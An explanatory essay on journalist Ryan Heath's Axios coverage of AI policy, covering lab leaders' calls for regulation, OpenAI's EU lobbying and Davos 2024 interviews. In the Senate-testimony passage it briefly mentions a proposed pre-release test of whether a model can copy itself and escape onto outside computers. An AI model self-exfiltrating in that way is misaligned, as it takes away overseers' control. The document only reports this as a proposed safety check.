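# Ryan Heath's Axios coverage of AI at Davos and of AI company leaders' policy positions

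## Ryan Heath and how Axios reported on AI

Ryan Heath is an Australian journalist and communications adviser who was global technology correspondent at Axios, a US news site, from spring 2023 to May 2024. He started a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of his work dealt with what governments wanted from the companies building AI and how those companies responded. He and Ina Fried, Axios's chief technology correspondent, co-wrote the site's daily AI newsletter, Axios AI+, which followed an older technology newsletter, Axios Login. He was also on the Axios team at the January 2024 World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, Switzerland.

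That coverage centred on the lab leaders, the chief executives and senior officers of the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The main legislation relevant to it was the EU AI Act, which includes duties for makers of general-purpose models. European negotiators were still arguing over the act for most of 2023.

### From the press office to the newsroom and back

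Heath began writing for national newspapers in Australia in 1999, according to Chris Roush's *Axios hires Heath to cover global technology*. An OECD speaker biography lists the Sydney Morning Herald among the papers he wrote for. He then spent seven years in the British civil service, though accounts of his work there differ slightly. Roush says he was a speechwriter, while PubAffairs, a network for people who work in lobbying and communications, says he advised six ministers on the media at the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The conference organiser HumanX says he was also chief of staff to Tony Blair's chief technology officer.

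In 2011 he moved to the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. He wrote speeches for its president, José Manuel Barroso, and was spokesman for Neelie Kroes, the vice president in charge of digital policy. *My Internet*, a 2016 profile from the Disruptive Competition Project, gives the fullest account of this period. Its writer discloses having become Heath's friend and, briefly, his housemate, so the tone is warm. Heath recalled of the internet, "I wasn't just using it, I was advocating for it." His causes included EU-wide broadband targets, an end to mobile roaming charges, and net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike.

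In April 2014 a Brussels court ruled that drivers for UberPOP, a ride service run by Uber, would face a €10,000 fine for picking up passengers. Kroes attacked the ruling on her blog. Heath explained the choice of a blog by saying that if the team had drafted an article, "it would have had five different lawyers' fingerprints on it". Someone who has watched lawyers tone down a statement has a fair idea of what to look for when a chief executive delivers a smooth one. But Heath did not come to the technology beat as a sceptic of the industry. The European commissioner's office had sided with a technology company against a local court, and Heath, her former spokesman, was still pleased about it two years later.

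After leaving the Commission, he joined Edelman, a public relations firm, as a senior adviser. According to PubAffairs, he advised on public affairs and media in London and Brussels, worked on new speechwriting services, and helped run the firm's Brussels forum. He can't have stayed long, since Kroes left office in late 2014 and Axios says he started his Politico newsletters in 2015.

At Politico he wrote Brussels Playbook, a morning email for people who work in and around the EU institutions, and later Davos Playbook, U.N. Playbook and Global Insider. In 2019 he moderated the first debate between candidates for president of the European Commission. Talking Biz News, a trade site on business journalism, reported his later promotion to editorial director for global growth. When the Disruptive Competition Project asked how Playbook worked, he said about 80% of its content came from digging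 by himself and his colleagues and 20% from tip-offs. The split is useful to know because a tip-off usually comes from somebody who wants the item to run.

Heath came to Axios knowing how EU law gets made, who goes to Davos, and how press lines are written. None of the published biographies mentions technical training or time in an AI laboratory. He would have had to rely on other people's tests to judge whether a model could do what its maker claimed. He did so in one item listed under his name by the Benton Institute, a US nonprofit that follows communications policy, which reports a study of more than 750 strategy consultants. The study found that AI helped them produce better work faster on many tasks, but made them less likely to reach correct solutions on tasks of similar difficulty that were outside the model's abilities. Of the ten items the institute lists, six are about AI and most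 involve governments or elections, including items on Congress, the United Nations and the EU's competition rules for Apple.

Heath stayed at Axios for only slightly more than a year, according to Roush's *Heath of Axios departs for legal tech company Robin AI*. Axios lists his last story on 2 May 2024 and the last newsletter he co-wrote on 10 May. On 29 May Robin AI (2024), a company that sold AI contract review to lawyers, announced him as its head of communications. In the announcement Heath said that his new employer's AI delivered "major gains without compromising safety or accuracy". He gave no figures to support this, the kind of claim his Axios newsletter was meant to question.

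Heath's move from covering Anthropic to promoting one of its customers, Robin AI, presents a modest conflict of interest. Robin AI had just built Anthropic's Claude 3 model into its product. The announcement does not give the date when he and the company began talking, so there is reason to read his items from spring 2024 with some care, but this falls well short of evidence that he slanted any of them.

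Heath has continued to publish about AI. In *EP 2 with Marietje Schaake, former member of the European Parliament* (2025), an episode of the podcast he hosted for his employer, Robin AI, he interviewed Schaake about who controls the technology. She complained that public debate has "a huge dependency on the framing and the information" that technology companies choose to release. Any reporter who covers AI faces this problem, but by then Heath was working for a technology company.

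Robin AI failed to raise money in 2025 and went up for a distressed sale, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft hires raft of Robin AI engineers to bolster its Word team*. Scissero bought its services arm that December. Microsoft then hired at least 18 former Robin AI employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Brings Former Robin AI Legal Tech Employees Into Fold* (2026).

Since December 2025 Heath has published interviews in *AI Leadership Lab* with executives who sell AI to businesses or advise on using it, two of them recorded at Davos. In March 2026 he interviewed the chief business officer of Perigon, a company that applies AI to news and real-time information. No AI lab leader had been a guest by then. The show is friendlier to its guests than Axios was. The notes for the interview with the head of Uniphore, an AI software company, list as a takeaway that "open, sovereign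 architecture" is non-negotiable, and later describe Uniphore's product as open and sovereign. Other episodes are more critical. In one, the chief executive of Veritone, another AI company, tells buyers to strike every mention of AI from a vendor's brochure and then ask why they want the software. By April 2026 HumanX was also billing Heath as a senior adviser to Weber Shandwick, a public relations firm, so he was working in media and public relations at the same time.

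### How an Axios item works

Three former Politico journalists, Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz, founded Axios in 2016. Heath also came to Axios from Politico, where he had written a Brussels version of Playbook, the Washington newsletter that Allen originally wrote. Most Axios stories have fewer than 300 words and consist largely of bullet points, which writers group under a few standard labels in bold. "Why it matters" introduces the reason to care, usually a single sentence. "What they're saying" introduces quotations, "Yes, but" a complication, and "Reality check" facts that count against a claim.

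Axios' *AI leaders* (2023), a 17 May item on a US Senate hearing, is a small example of the pattern. Under "What they're saying", it reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two other witnesses all want international bodies to help set standards and monitor AI. Altman suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a model. Under "Reality check", Axios then says that AI was still more likely to cause a range of near-term harms than Congress was to pass rules against them.

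A reader with half a minute gets both the request and a reason to doubt that anything will come of it. A longer newspaper story might put the doubt in the fifteenth paragraph, where few people would reach it. This strength of the short format suits a beat on which executives make large promises about the future.

Altman and the others asked for oversight, but the doubt in the "Reality check" is about Congress. It doesn't address whether OpenAI would tolerate an inspector, or what an inspector of AI models would inspect. It is also a reasonable forecast rather than a fact, and the label makes it sound more certain than it would in ordinary prose.

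The bullet format also shortens the proposals. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted safety testing in the style of clinical trials for drugs, but his bullet omits who would run the trials and what would count as failing one. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing agencies to deal with the riskiest uses instead of waiting for a new AI regulator. The headline, "AI leaders: Please regulate us", combines these quite different requests into one. Such a short format mostly loses the conditions attached to a position, along with any record of what the same executive said last year or told lawmakers in private. A writer with space for one counterpoint has to choose which to include, and readers don't see the others.

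The labels don't guarantee scepticism either. That takes an editor with a reason to include awkward facts. In January 2025, some months after Heath took over communications at Robin AI, the company announced a new chief technology officer in a press release with much the same format (Robin AI, 2025). "Why it matters" introduced the new officer's earlier jobs at Nintendo and Stripe, and "Behind the scenes" introduced his duties, which would put the company "on a path to IPO" (a stock market listing). The release names no author, so it is unclear whether Heath wrote it. Within a year the company was up for distressed sale.

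### The Forum's programme and Axios House

Events described as "at Davos" may be part of the World Economic Forum's official programme or held separately in the town during the same week. The Forum, a Swiss foundation, chooses the speakers and topics for its programme, which is for invited participants and takes place mostly in the town's congress centre. Companies, governments and news organisations take over shops and hotels for the week to hold their own events. Axios holds its events at Axios House, and remarks an executive makes on stage there are not part of the Forum's proceedings.

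In 2024 Axios ran its programme from 14 to 18 January, and sponsors paid for most of it. Axios thanks the sponsor by name under each sponsored event. Ten panel events carried such a note, and a senior person from the sponsor spoke at all ten. HP's chief executive spoke at the session HP sponsored on AI and the workforce, and Pfizer's chief executive spoke at the one Pfizer sponsored on building trust in health technology. Altman appeared in a session called "The Democratization of AI", and Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, appeared in another on AI and digital transformation. The chip company Qualcomm sponsored both and had an executive in each.

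Qualcomm also sponsored a set of short recorded talks with its own people, some titled "View From the Top". Viewers cannot tell from that title alone that the guest's employer is paying, and have to find the thank-you line to learn this. Another clue is that the interviewer, where Axios names one, is its publisher, Nicholas Johnston, and a publisher looks after the business side of a news organisation.

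The disclosure clearly identifies who paid, but it doesn't show whether the sponsor had a say in the other guests or saw the questions beforehand. Sponsorship doesn't prove that the questioning was soft, which can only be judged from what the interviewers asked. It did affect who was on stage, though. A company that sells AI hardware had a seat next to the lab leaders because it paid for the event, and no critic of the industry could count on getting a seat that way.

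### Working out who wrote what

Heath and Fried shared the Axios AI+ newsletter and wrote many of its items together, so a given line may be Heath's, Fried's, or the work of both. Stored copies of Axios web pages have also often lost their bylines. In later publicity for Heath, HumanX credits him with having "created" the newsletter, but "co-author" is the safer description. Axios, which published the newsletter, calls him its co-author, and Robin AI also wrote only that he had co-authored it, even though it had good reason to flatter a new hire.

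It is sensible to credit Heath only where a newsletter edition, a byline or an outside index names him, and to credit Axios for everything else. A byline establishes who wrote a story. A newsletter edition with his name at the top makes him responsible for the whole edition, but doesn't show who drafted a given paragraph. The Benton Institute's index lists his name with particular items, including "Tech industry keeps outracing the government", about the White House's meeting with AI chief executives on 4 May 2023. Because the index omits dates and co-authors, it can show that he worked on a story but not that he wrote it alone.

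Attributing the Davos sessions requires the most care because Axios named eight staff members, including Heath, as moderators at Axios House in 2024 but did not match all of them to sessions. Fried conducted the interview with Altman there, the best-known of the week.

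## 2023: AI company leaders ask for regulation, and Heath checks their words

On 4 May 2023, chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google met officials at the White House to talk about the risks of AI. According to the White House (2023) summary, they discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to verify that the systems were safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The executives promised to keep talking to the administration, but the summary includes no firmer commitment from them.

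Heath's report the next day, Axios' *Tech industry keeps outracing the government*, covered the meeting alongside a gathering a few blocks away, where antitrust officials and activists were reviewing their campaign against the big technology companies. They had little to show for five years of hearings and lawsuits. Heath thought the industry was already far ahead of its would-be regulators on AI too, though it was still early. President Biden had told the executives to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. In his "Reality check", Heath wrote that they were already releasing products that "aren't fully ready", and cited Altman's statement that people should not rely on ChatGPT "for anything important right now".

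Quoting an executive against himself works well for a reporter who can't test the product. But Altman wrote those words in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI had since released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Heath gives no date, so a reader would take the remark as Altman's view in May. The complaint still holds, because OpenAI had released a system to the public that its own chief executive thought was unreliable. The government had few means of addressing this. Its draft rules would not go out for comment until the summer, and they covered only the federal government's own use of AI. Three days later Heath reported in Axios (2023) that China was already finishing consultation on its second round of rules for generative AI.

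### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google proposed

Heath gathered the companies' proposals in "Zero chance for global AI regulation", the lead item of the 30 May edition of Axios Login, which he hosted (Axios, 2023).

OpenAI's proposal was the most detailed. In a blog post on 22 May, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely companies could deploy a model, and set security requirements. AI Impacts (2023), a research project that collected the labs' policy statements, reproduces more of the post. The authority would cover only projects above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, and the founders thought tracking computing and energy use might make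 this enforceable. Companies would first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, then individual countries would put it into law, and the international body would come last. The founders wanted that body to focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and to leave matters such as what a chatbot may say to each country.

Altman had proposed a domestic version to the US Senate on 16 May. A new agency would license any project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

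Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also wanted governments to license models, and he wanted watermarks on AI-generated content. He supported specific rules for each layer of the technology: applications, the models underneath them, and the infrastructure that runs the models. Heath pointed out that Smith had not explained how any of this could work globally. He also noted that Microsoft funded OpenAI, which is a good reason not to treat the two companies' opinions as independent.

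The article gives Pichai one sentence, which says he told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he supported a global treaty system for AI. He asked for much less in May. Moon (2023), in *How three tech insiders view AI regulation*, reports that he used a Financial Times article to ask for policies that weigh AI's likely harms against its benefits, and for a partnership between the United States and Europe. Moon also quotes Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, who wanted less still. He preferred an agreement among the main developers because he thought nobody outside the industry understood the technology well enough to manage it.

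In his summary, Heath kept OpenAI's sequence of companies, countries and then the world, but left out the threshold, saying only that the founders had "superintelligence" in mind. The omission later mattered because the best defence of OpenAI's conduct in Europe depends on where that threshold lies.

### Do global rules need a catastrophe?

Heath doubted all three proposals because, he wrote, there was no precedent for global regulation of a dangerous field or technology "without the cue of some catastrophic event". The United Nations came out of the Second World War. The IAEA opened 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after that. Even then, he added, India, Pakistan and North Korea went on to build warheads. His fastest modern example was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone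 layer. By his account, work began in 1985, the US Senate ratified the treaty in 1988, and it took effect in 1989, so banning around 100 chemicals took four years.

The headline claims more than the article does. "Zero chance" rules out global regulation altogether, but the first sentence says that it "will likely take an AI-related catastrophe" to bring such rules about, which leaves some chance of rules even without one. The web version ran nearly the same text under a milder headline, Axios' *Don't hold your breath for global AI rules* (2023). The first sentence also refers to "any international rulebook", which would include the law the EU was well on its way to passing for 27 countries. Heath presumably meant rules for the whole world, but he doesn't say so.

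The Montreal case fits his argument less well than he supposed. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. Governments signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica. They agreed on the protocol itself in September 1987, while researchers were still working out what had caused the hole. Governments acted on measured damage and a forecast of worse to come, without waiting for a disaster like Hiroshima.

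He also made the treaty sound more complete than it was. The 1987 text covered eight chemicals and required countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments turned the cuts into bans and extended the list to nearly 100 substances. The first rules came in less than four years and the full ban took longer, which would help someone arguing for a modest early agreement on AI. But only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, they had possible substitutes, and scientists could measure ozone. AI had no agreed measure of that kind in 2023, although OpenAI's idea of tracking computing power was an attempt at one.

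The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons is a clearer counterexample to Heath's claim that there had never been a global rule on a specific technology without a catastrophe first. Governments added the ban to an existing UN convention on conventional weapons before such lasers had come into wide use in war, and it took effect in 1998. A defender of Heath's view could answer that this was an easy case, because the ban was narrow, few armies badly wanted the weapon, and there were no inspectors to enforce it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a weaker counterexample. It banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed them there, but its negotiators had Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis to think about.

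His claim is stronger if it covers only inspectorates with real powers, which is what OpenAI was asking for. But the nuclear history suggests that a catastrophe isn't enough on its own. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union blocked it. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. On this reading, the relationship between the leading powers, which for AI are the United States and China, matters at least as much as the size of the shock. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, drew on the same history two weeks after Heath and called setting up a nuclear-style body quickly enough "likely a pipe dream".

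Axios repeated the catastrophe argument in September, when most leaders of the permanent members of the Security Council stayed away from the UN's annual debate. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted a global body to monitor AI, but admitted that the UN had "no power at all" to bring the superpowers together. Axios' *UN deadlocked over regulating AI* (2023) also said, as Heath's May article had not, that effective limits on AI don't depend on a new global agency or treaty. The EU could regulate companies that wanted to sell there even if the UN never acted.

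### Whether the companies meant it

In his sharpest criticism in the May article, under "Reality check", Heath wrote that the chief executives had given regulation unusually strong support in theory but that their actions were "often inconsistent", much like the social media companies' resistance to regulation in the 2010s. He gave three pieces of evidence, which differ considerably in quality.

Heath's weakest charge is that ChatGPT did not comply with the OECD's AI principles, which, he wrote, "demand explainable AI". Those principles are voluntary, and under them developers should provide meaningful information suited to the context and the state of the art. Nobody at the time could fully explain why a large language model gave a particular answer, so the charge would have applied to all such models. Heath also noted that Google was keeping its Bard chatbot out of the EU and Canada without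 saying why, and guessed that privacy investigations into ChatGPT were part of the reason. He was probably right about the EU, because Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that Google had not yet given it enough information about privacy. But if Google held Bard back because of privacy rules, it may have been taking those rules seriously.

The third is much better. In the week before the article, Altman had floated leaving the EU because of "over-regulation", then backtracked on the Friday. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) gives a fuller account. Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, about which he had "a lot" of criticisms. He later said that the company had no plans to leave. Heath left out the condition, which makes the threat sound blunter than it was. The timing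 was still awkward, because Altman spoke two days after publishing his call for an international inspectorate, and he was criticising the most advanced attempt anywhere to regulate his products.

Perrigo's article appeared in TIME on 20 June, three weeks after Heath's, and drew on records Heath had not had of what OpenAI told officials in private. TIME obtained the documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They show that OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the act would treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", which would bring strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In a seven-page white paper sent in September 2022, the company wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that people could put the model to high-risk uses.

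In the paper, OpenAI objected to an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if they produced text or images that could pass for human work. It proposed relying instead on another part of the act, which required providers to label AI-generated content and tell users when they were dealing with an AI. OpenAI also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check. It also sought freedom to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment.

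Much of this happened. The version the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. It gave makers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosure about copyrighted training material. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. The documents can't show that OpenAI's paper was the reason, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. Parliament's text was only its position for the last round of negotiations with national governments.

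OpenAI replied that it had provided the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the goal of building and using AI tools safely. Altman's own proposals support a stronger defence. He had asked for licences for the most capable models, and OpenAI told the Senate that it meant future generations, likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". Someone who holds that view can consistently oppose a law that puts GPT-3 in the high-risk class by default. OpenAI also accepted some binding duties in the European law, such as those on labelling, and a spokesperson said that it had supported the separate category for foundation models.

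The problem with this defence is that it suited OpenAI so well. A threshold set above everything on the market would not have affected the company that year, while the European rules would have applied to products it was already selling. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures, but that when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum, "they say no". The white paper partly supports him, because it describes the company's safeguards at length and then suggests that they should keep its systems out of the high-risk class. This doesn't prove that Altman was insincere about future models, but it does suggest that Heath's "inconsistent" was a fair word for a company that asked for regulation in general while working to lighten the European rules.

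### From the Senate forum to the end of the year

In September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, brought Altman, Pichai, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others to a closed meeting with more than 60 senators. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* reports that he asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The question was easy to agree with because a raised hand could mean support for a licensing agency, for research money, or for a federal law that stopped states from passing stricter laws. Senators could not question the executives directly, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to the arrangement. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, thought legislation was possible within a year, while Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that Congress was not ready.

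The White House acted first, with an executive order that Biden issued in October. Heath pointed out in Axios (2023) that the order didn't include a licensing regime for the most advanced models, the idea Altman had pressed hardest. It required developers to share safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that excluded nearly every model then available. Heath noted that it wasn't clear what the government could do if it disliked the results, and warned that a later president could reverse the order.

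That same week the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The Axios (2023) newsletter that Heath hosted on 2 November covers the summit's declaration in one line and says it was signed on Tuesday, the day before the summit opened. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), a fuller story published the next day, has no byline in its surviving form. It called the summit "a win" for Musk, Altman and others who had warned of existential threats while building AI themselves, and said that 27 governments, including China's, had agreed to test models before and after release. This seems to combine two documents. *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope* (Coulter and Sandle, 2023), a Reuters story, reported that 28 nations including China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risks. The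 UK government statement on testing listed only ten countries and the EU, and did not include China. Neither document was binding, so Heath's forecast from May still held, but governments had at least begun to cooperate without waiting for a disaster.

By then the suspicion that the companies wanted regulation for their own ends had spread well beyond Brussels campaigners. On 8 November Axios (2023) published a story by Margaret Talev and Heath on a survey of 216 computer science professors at leading US universities. In it, 56% called AI company leaders somewhat or extremely disingenuous in their calls for regulation. Talev and Heath connect this to the charge that big companies like rules because smaller rivals would struggle to meet them, a form of regulatory capture. Training in computer science gives the professors no special insight into executives' motives, so the result is better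 evidence that they distrust the executives than that the executives are dishonest.

Investors were making the same accusation more forcefully. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, carried a report in which Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned governments against rules that "only the largest firms can satisfy". Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that the big companies did not speak for most of the people who had built the industry. Both men had money in companies that such rules might burden. In response, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a post in which Altman supported regulating established companies with powerful models but told governments to be careful not to damage competition.

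Axios' *Poll* (2023), which the Benton Institute lists under Heath's name, reports a Morning Consult survey of 2,203 US adults in late October. Regulating AI ranked 11th of 15 priorities. The headline says that AI regulation "is not a priority for Americans", which again overstates the story, because 27% called it a top priority and a further 33% called it important but a lower priority. In the same poll, 69% were concerned about the development of AI and 78% wanted political advertisements to disclose how they had used it, though people who worry about AI can still put health care first. Heath inferred that Congress might leave the matter until after the 2024 election. The ranking supports this, since legislators have limited time and tend to spend it on voters' top priorities.

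Heath returned to the UN in December. Just Security, a law and policy site, credits him with the story that the United States was circulating a draft General Assembly resolution on "AI for good and for all". In Axios' *Scoop* (2023), US ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield called the hope of winning over all 193 members "crazily ambitious" and said that the Americans, as leading producers of AI, had "a special obligation to lead on this topic". The lab leaders had made much the same case for themselves all year. The story says that governments "would be bound" to support several kinds of oversight, but General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) acknowledged in March when China agreed to co-sponsor the text. The December story also had a "Yes, but" section, where Heath discussed America's isolation in that week's vote on Gaza but did not mention this more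 basic weakness of the resolution.

His last long piece of the year on the politics of AI, in the 18 December edition of Axios (2023), described a "middle road" between people who feared losing control of AI and people who wanted full speed ahead. He placed big banks, philanthropists, the White House, trade unions and a few specialised investors in this middle group, all trying to get some use out of AI while limiting its immediate harms. He thought this loose coalition might take some of the pressure off Congress to regulate, though he also wrote that some of its members saw AI safety as "a cash cow". He excluded the largest developers, writing that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were "flooring the pedal on deployment" while making broad but vague commitments to caution. He supported his account of the coalition with figures, such as more than $200 million in philanthropic pledges and a 43%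 rise in responsible-AI staff at large US banks between May and September, but gave none for his claim about the developers.

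## Davos, January 2024: what AI leaders said and what they were asked

Four weeks after writing that the biggest AI developers were "flooring the pedal", Heath was in Davos, where their executives were giving many interviews. The World Economic Forum's meeting ran from 15 to 19 January 2024 and drew close to 3,000 people from 120 countries, according to Feingold's *In pictures* (2024).

The Forum made AI one of its four official themes, alongside security, growth and jobs, and climate (Digital Watch, *AI and Digital @ WEF 2024 in Davos*, 2024). Nover, in *AI takes center stage at Davos*, counted more than 30 scheduled events about AI. The whole meeting had more than 450 sessions and workshops (IT-Online, 2024), so only about one in 15 was an AI event. But AI kept coming up in the other sessions. Whiting (2024), writing for the Forum in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, said that "barely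 an hour" passed without a mention of it. Whiting reports that in a session on banking, a senior IMF official worried that banks using the same AI would all move together and deepen booms and busts.

The day-by-day guide by Pomeroy and Myers (2024), in *AI*, lists official sessions on medicine, jobs, schools, copyright, diplomacy and whether film studios should recreate dead actors. Brad Smith of Microsoft sat on a governance panel with American, European and Singaporean officials and predicted that national rules would converge because people "actually care about a lot of the same things".

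AI was harder to avoid outside the congress centre, where technology and consulting firms had filled the windows of their rented shops with AI slogans. The displays reflected marketing budgets, though, and many of the same windows had advertised crypto two years earlier. Heath opened the 18 January edition of Axios AI+ by saying that Davos was "still drowning in AI".

### Fried's interview with Altman

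Sam Altman attended Davos for the first time. He spoke at Microsoft and Salesforce events and gave on-stage interviews to Bloomberg and Axios, according to Axios' *At Davos, businesses look to move from talk to action on AI*. Ina Fried interviewed him at Axios House on Wednesday 17 January. Heath's one documented contribution was suggesting that morning that she wear Meta's camera glasses, which streamed the conversation to Instagram. Axios (2024) reported in its summary of the week that Altman told her he found them "very strange".

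The written account, Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways* (2024), starts with the values built into AI products. Altman expected future versions to give different answers to users with different values, and thought this would make many people uncomfortable. He said the user's country mattered somewhat less. He called a country wanting all gay people killed "well out of bounds", but said a different culture might accept other things that he personally did not. Few people would dispute his example, and the article doesn't report his view on milder but harder cases, such as a government that forbids criticism of its leaders.

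On elections, Altman admitted he was "nervous" but said he wanted to avoid "fighting the last war" on misinformation. He did not say how many people OpenAI had working on the problem, and he rejected the idea that a large team would solve it. Axios called him "defensive" and pointed out that Meta and TikTok had far more people on election security. Altman had a point, since OpenAI did not run a social network and had no feed of posts to police. The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024) reported the same answer but raised a better objection: the newspaper had found the year before that OpenAI did not enforce its existing rules on political targeting. Within days, the company enforced them at least once, suspending the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. On 22 January, Axios described the suspension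 as OpenAI's first known restriction of AI in a political campaign.

Altman said OpenAI had decided to allow military use of its models because it wanted to support the US government, and that there were many things it would "have to start slowly on". The article does not mention how the company had made the change. Five days earlier, The Intercept (2024) had reported that OpenAI "quietly deleted" the ban from its usage policy. The new policy still prohibited users from developing weapons, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego. In that report, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said many people had read the old wording as ruling out uses the company approved of. That is a reasonable explanation for rewriting the rule, but not for doing so unannounced. The shorter version of the interview in the 17 January edition of Axios AI+ omitted the answer about military use.

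Axios labelled only one answer a dodge, and it was about training data. The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need the paper's articles to build good models. He said it could respect an opt-out but could not avoid training on copies that other people had spread around the web. Fried asked whether he would oversee building a model trained only on licensed and public-domain material. He replied, "I wish I had an easy yes or no answer." The label is fair. Even if no single source matters much, as he maintained, OpenAI might not be able to do without all the unlicensed sources at once, which is what Fried's question was about.

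She also asked about his investments outside OpenAI, which ranged from nuclear fusion to chip-making. Altman answered, "OpenAI is what I am doing." He said it was a "misrepresentation" that he had side projects that did nothing for the company, though he still backed start-ups he had funded before joining. Axios treated the issue as whether he was too busy to oversee a technology he thought could destroy humanity. His reply mostly addresses that concern, but it adds to a concern about conflicts of interest, which the article doesn't raise. An AI company buys enormous amounts of electricity and computing hardware, so a chief executive with stakes in energy and chip companies could end up on both sides of a deal.

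Altman said he wasn't sure of the exact employment status of Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had joined in the board's brief removal of Altman in November. Axios wrote that Sutskever had resigned, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's answer. Sutskever had lost his board seat but did not leave the company until May.

### Altman on regulation

The published account of Fried's interview with Altman includes nothing from him on regulation, a subject he had spent much of 2023 on. Fried may still have asked about it, since the write-up is only a few hundred words long and leaves out most of the conversation. Axios put the full recording on its Instagram account.

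Altman touched on regulation the next day, on an official panel chaired by Fareed Zakaria of CNN. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said that OpenAI released its technology in steps so that institutions had time "to figure out how to regulate it". He said it was up to companies like his to find a way for society to help decide the values of AI systems, the safety thresholds and "what kind of global coordination we need". He proposed no agency, licence or inspection. Zakaria asked Jeremy Hunt, Britain's finance minister, rather than Altman, whether governments should regulate AI, and Hunt wanted a "light touch".

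CNN reported, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that both Altman and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, stressed the need to regulate AI. That overstates the remark it quotes from Altman, who said it's good for people to fear the downsides and for companies to be "held to a high standard". This doesn't commit him to supporting any law. Benioff was somewhat more direct. He wanted a "good healthy partnership" with regulators and called the past decade of social media a disaster.

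Nover reports that Altman, in a podcast with Bill Gates in January 2024, again suggested a global agency modelled on the IAEA for systems far more powerful than GPT-4. At Davos, he instead emphasised releasing the technology, saying on the panel that the "only way" to manage the risks was to put it in people's hands and correct course along the way. Licensing, by contrast, requires permission before release. As in 2023, the two views are compatible if only much stronger models need a licence, but nobody on stage asked him how powerful a model would have to be to need one.

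He also admitted that the techniques for making models behave as intended would probably not work "all the way to much more powerful systems", and that OpenAI would have to invent new ones. This deserved a follow-up question about what the company would do if its models got stronger before it had the new techniques. Zakaria instead asked Benioff for his view, and Benioff talked about a Gucci call centre whose revenue had risen 30% with Salesforce's software.

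### Karp, Ibrahim and Maydell

Alex Karp runs Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells to armies and intelligence agencies. He told Mike Allen, an Axios co-founder, that within 10 years around 95% of the world's top technology companies would be American. He thought AI would bring very large economic growth to only a handful of countries and companies, which would cause political and social "dislocation". He called Europe's start-up scene "anemic". He also wanted the US government to tell technology companies that they could not work both in America and with its adversaries.

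The item ran without a named writer in the 18 January edition, which Heath opened. It doesn't define "top" or give the American share at the time, so the forecast is hard to test. If "top" means the 20 largest companies by market value, the forecast leaves room for only one foreign company, and TSMC, Samsung, Tencent and ASML were all in or near that group. Karp also had an interest in the message, because his company sells to Western governments and gains if they treat technology as a contest between blocs. The item's "Yes, but" is only another quotation from Karp, who said that growth with crazy politics is better than nice politics without growth.

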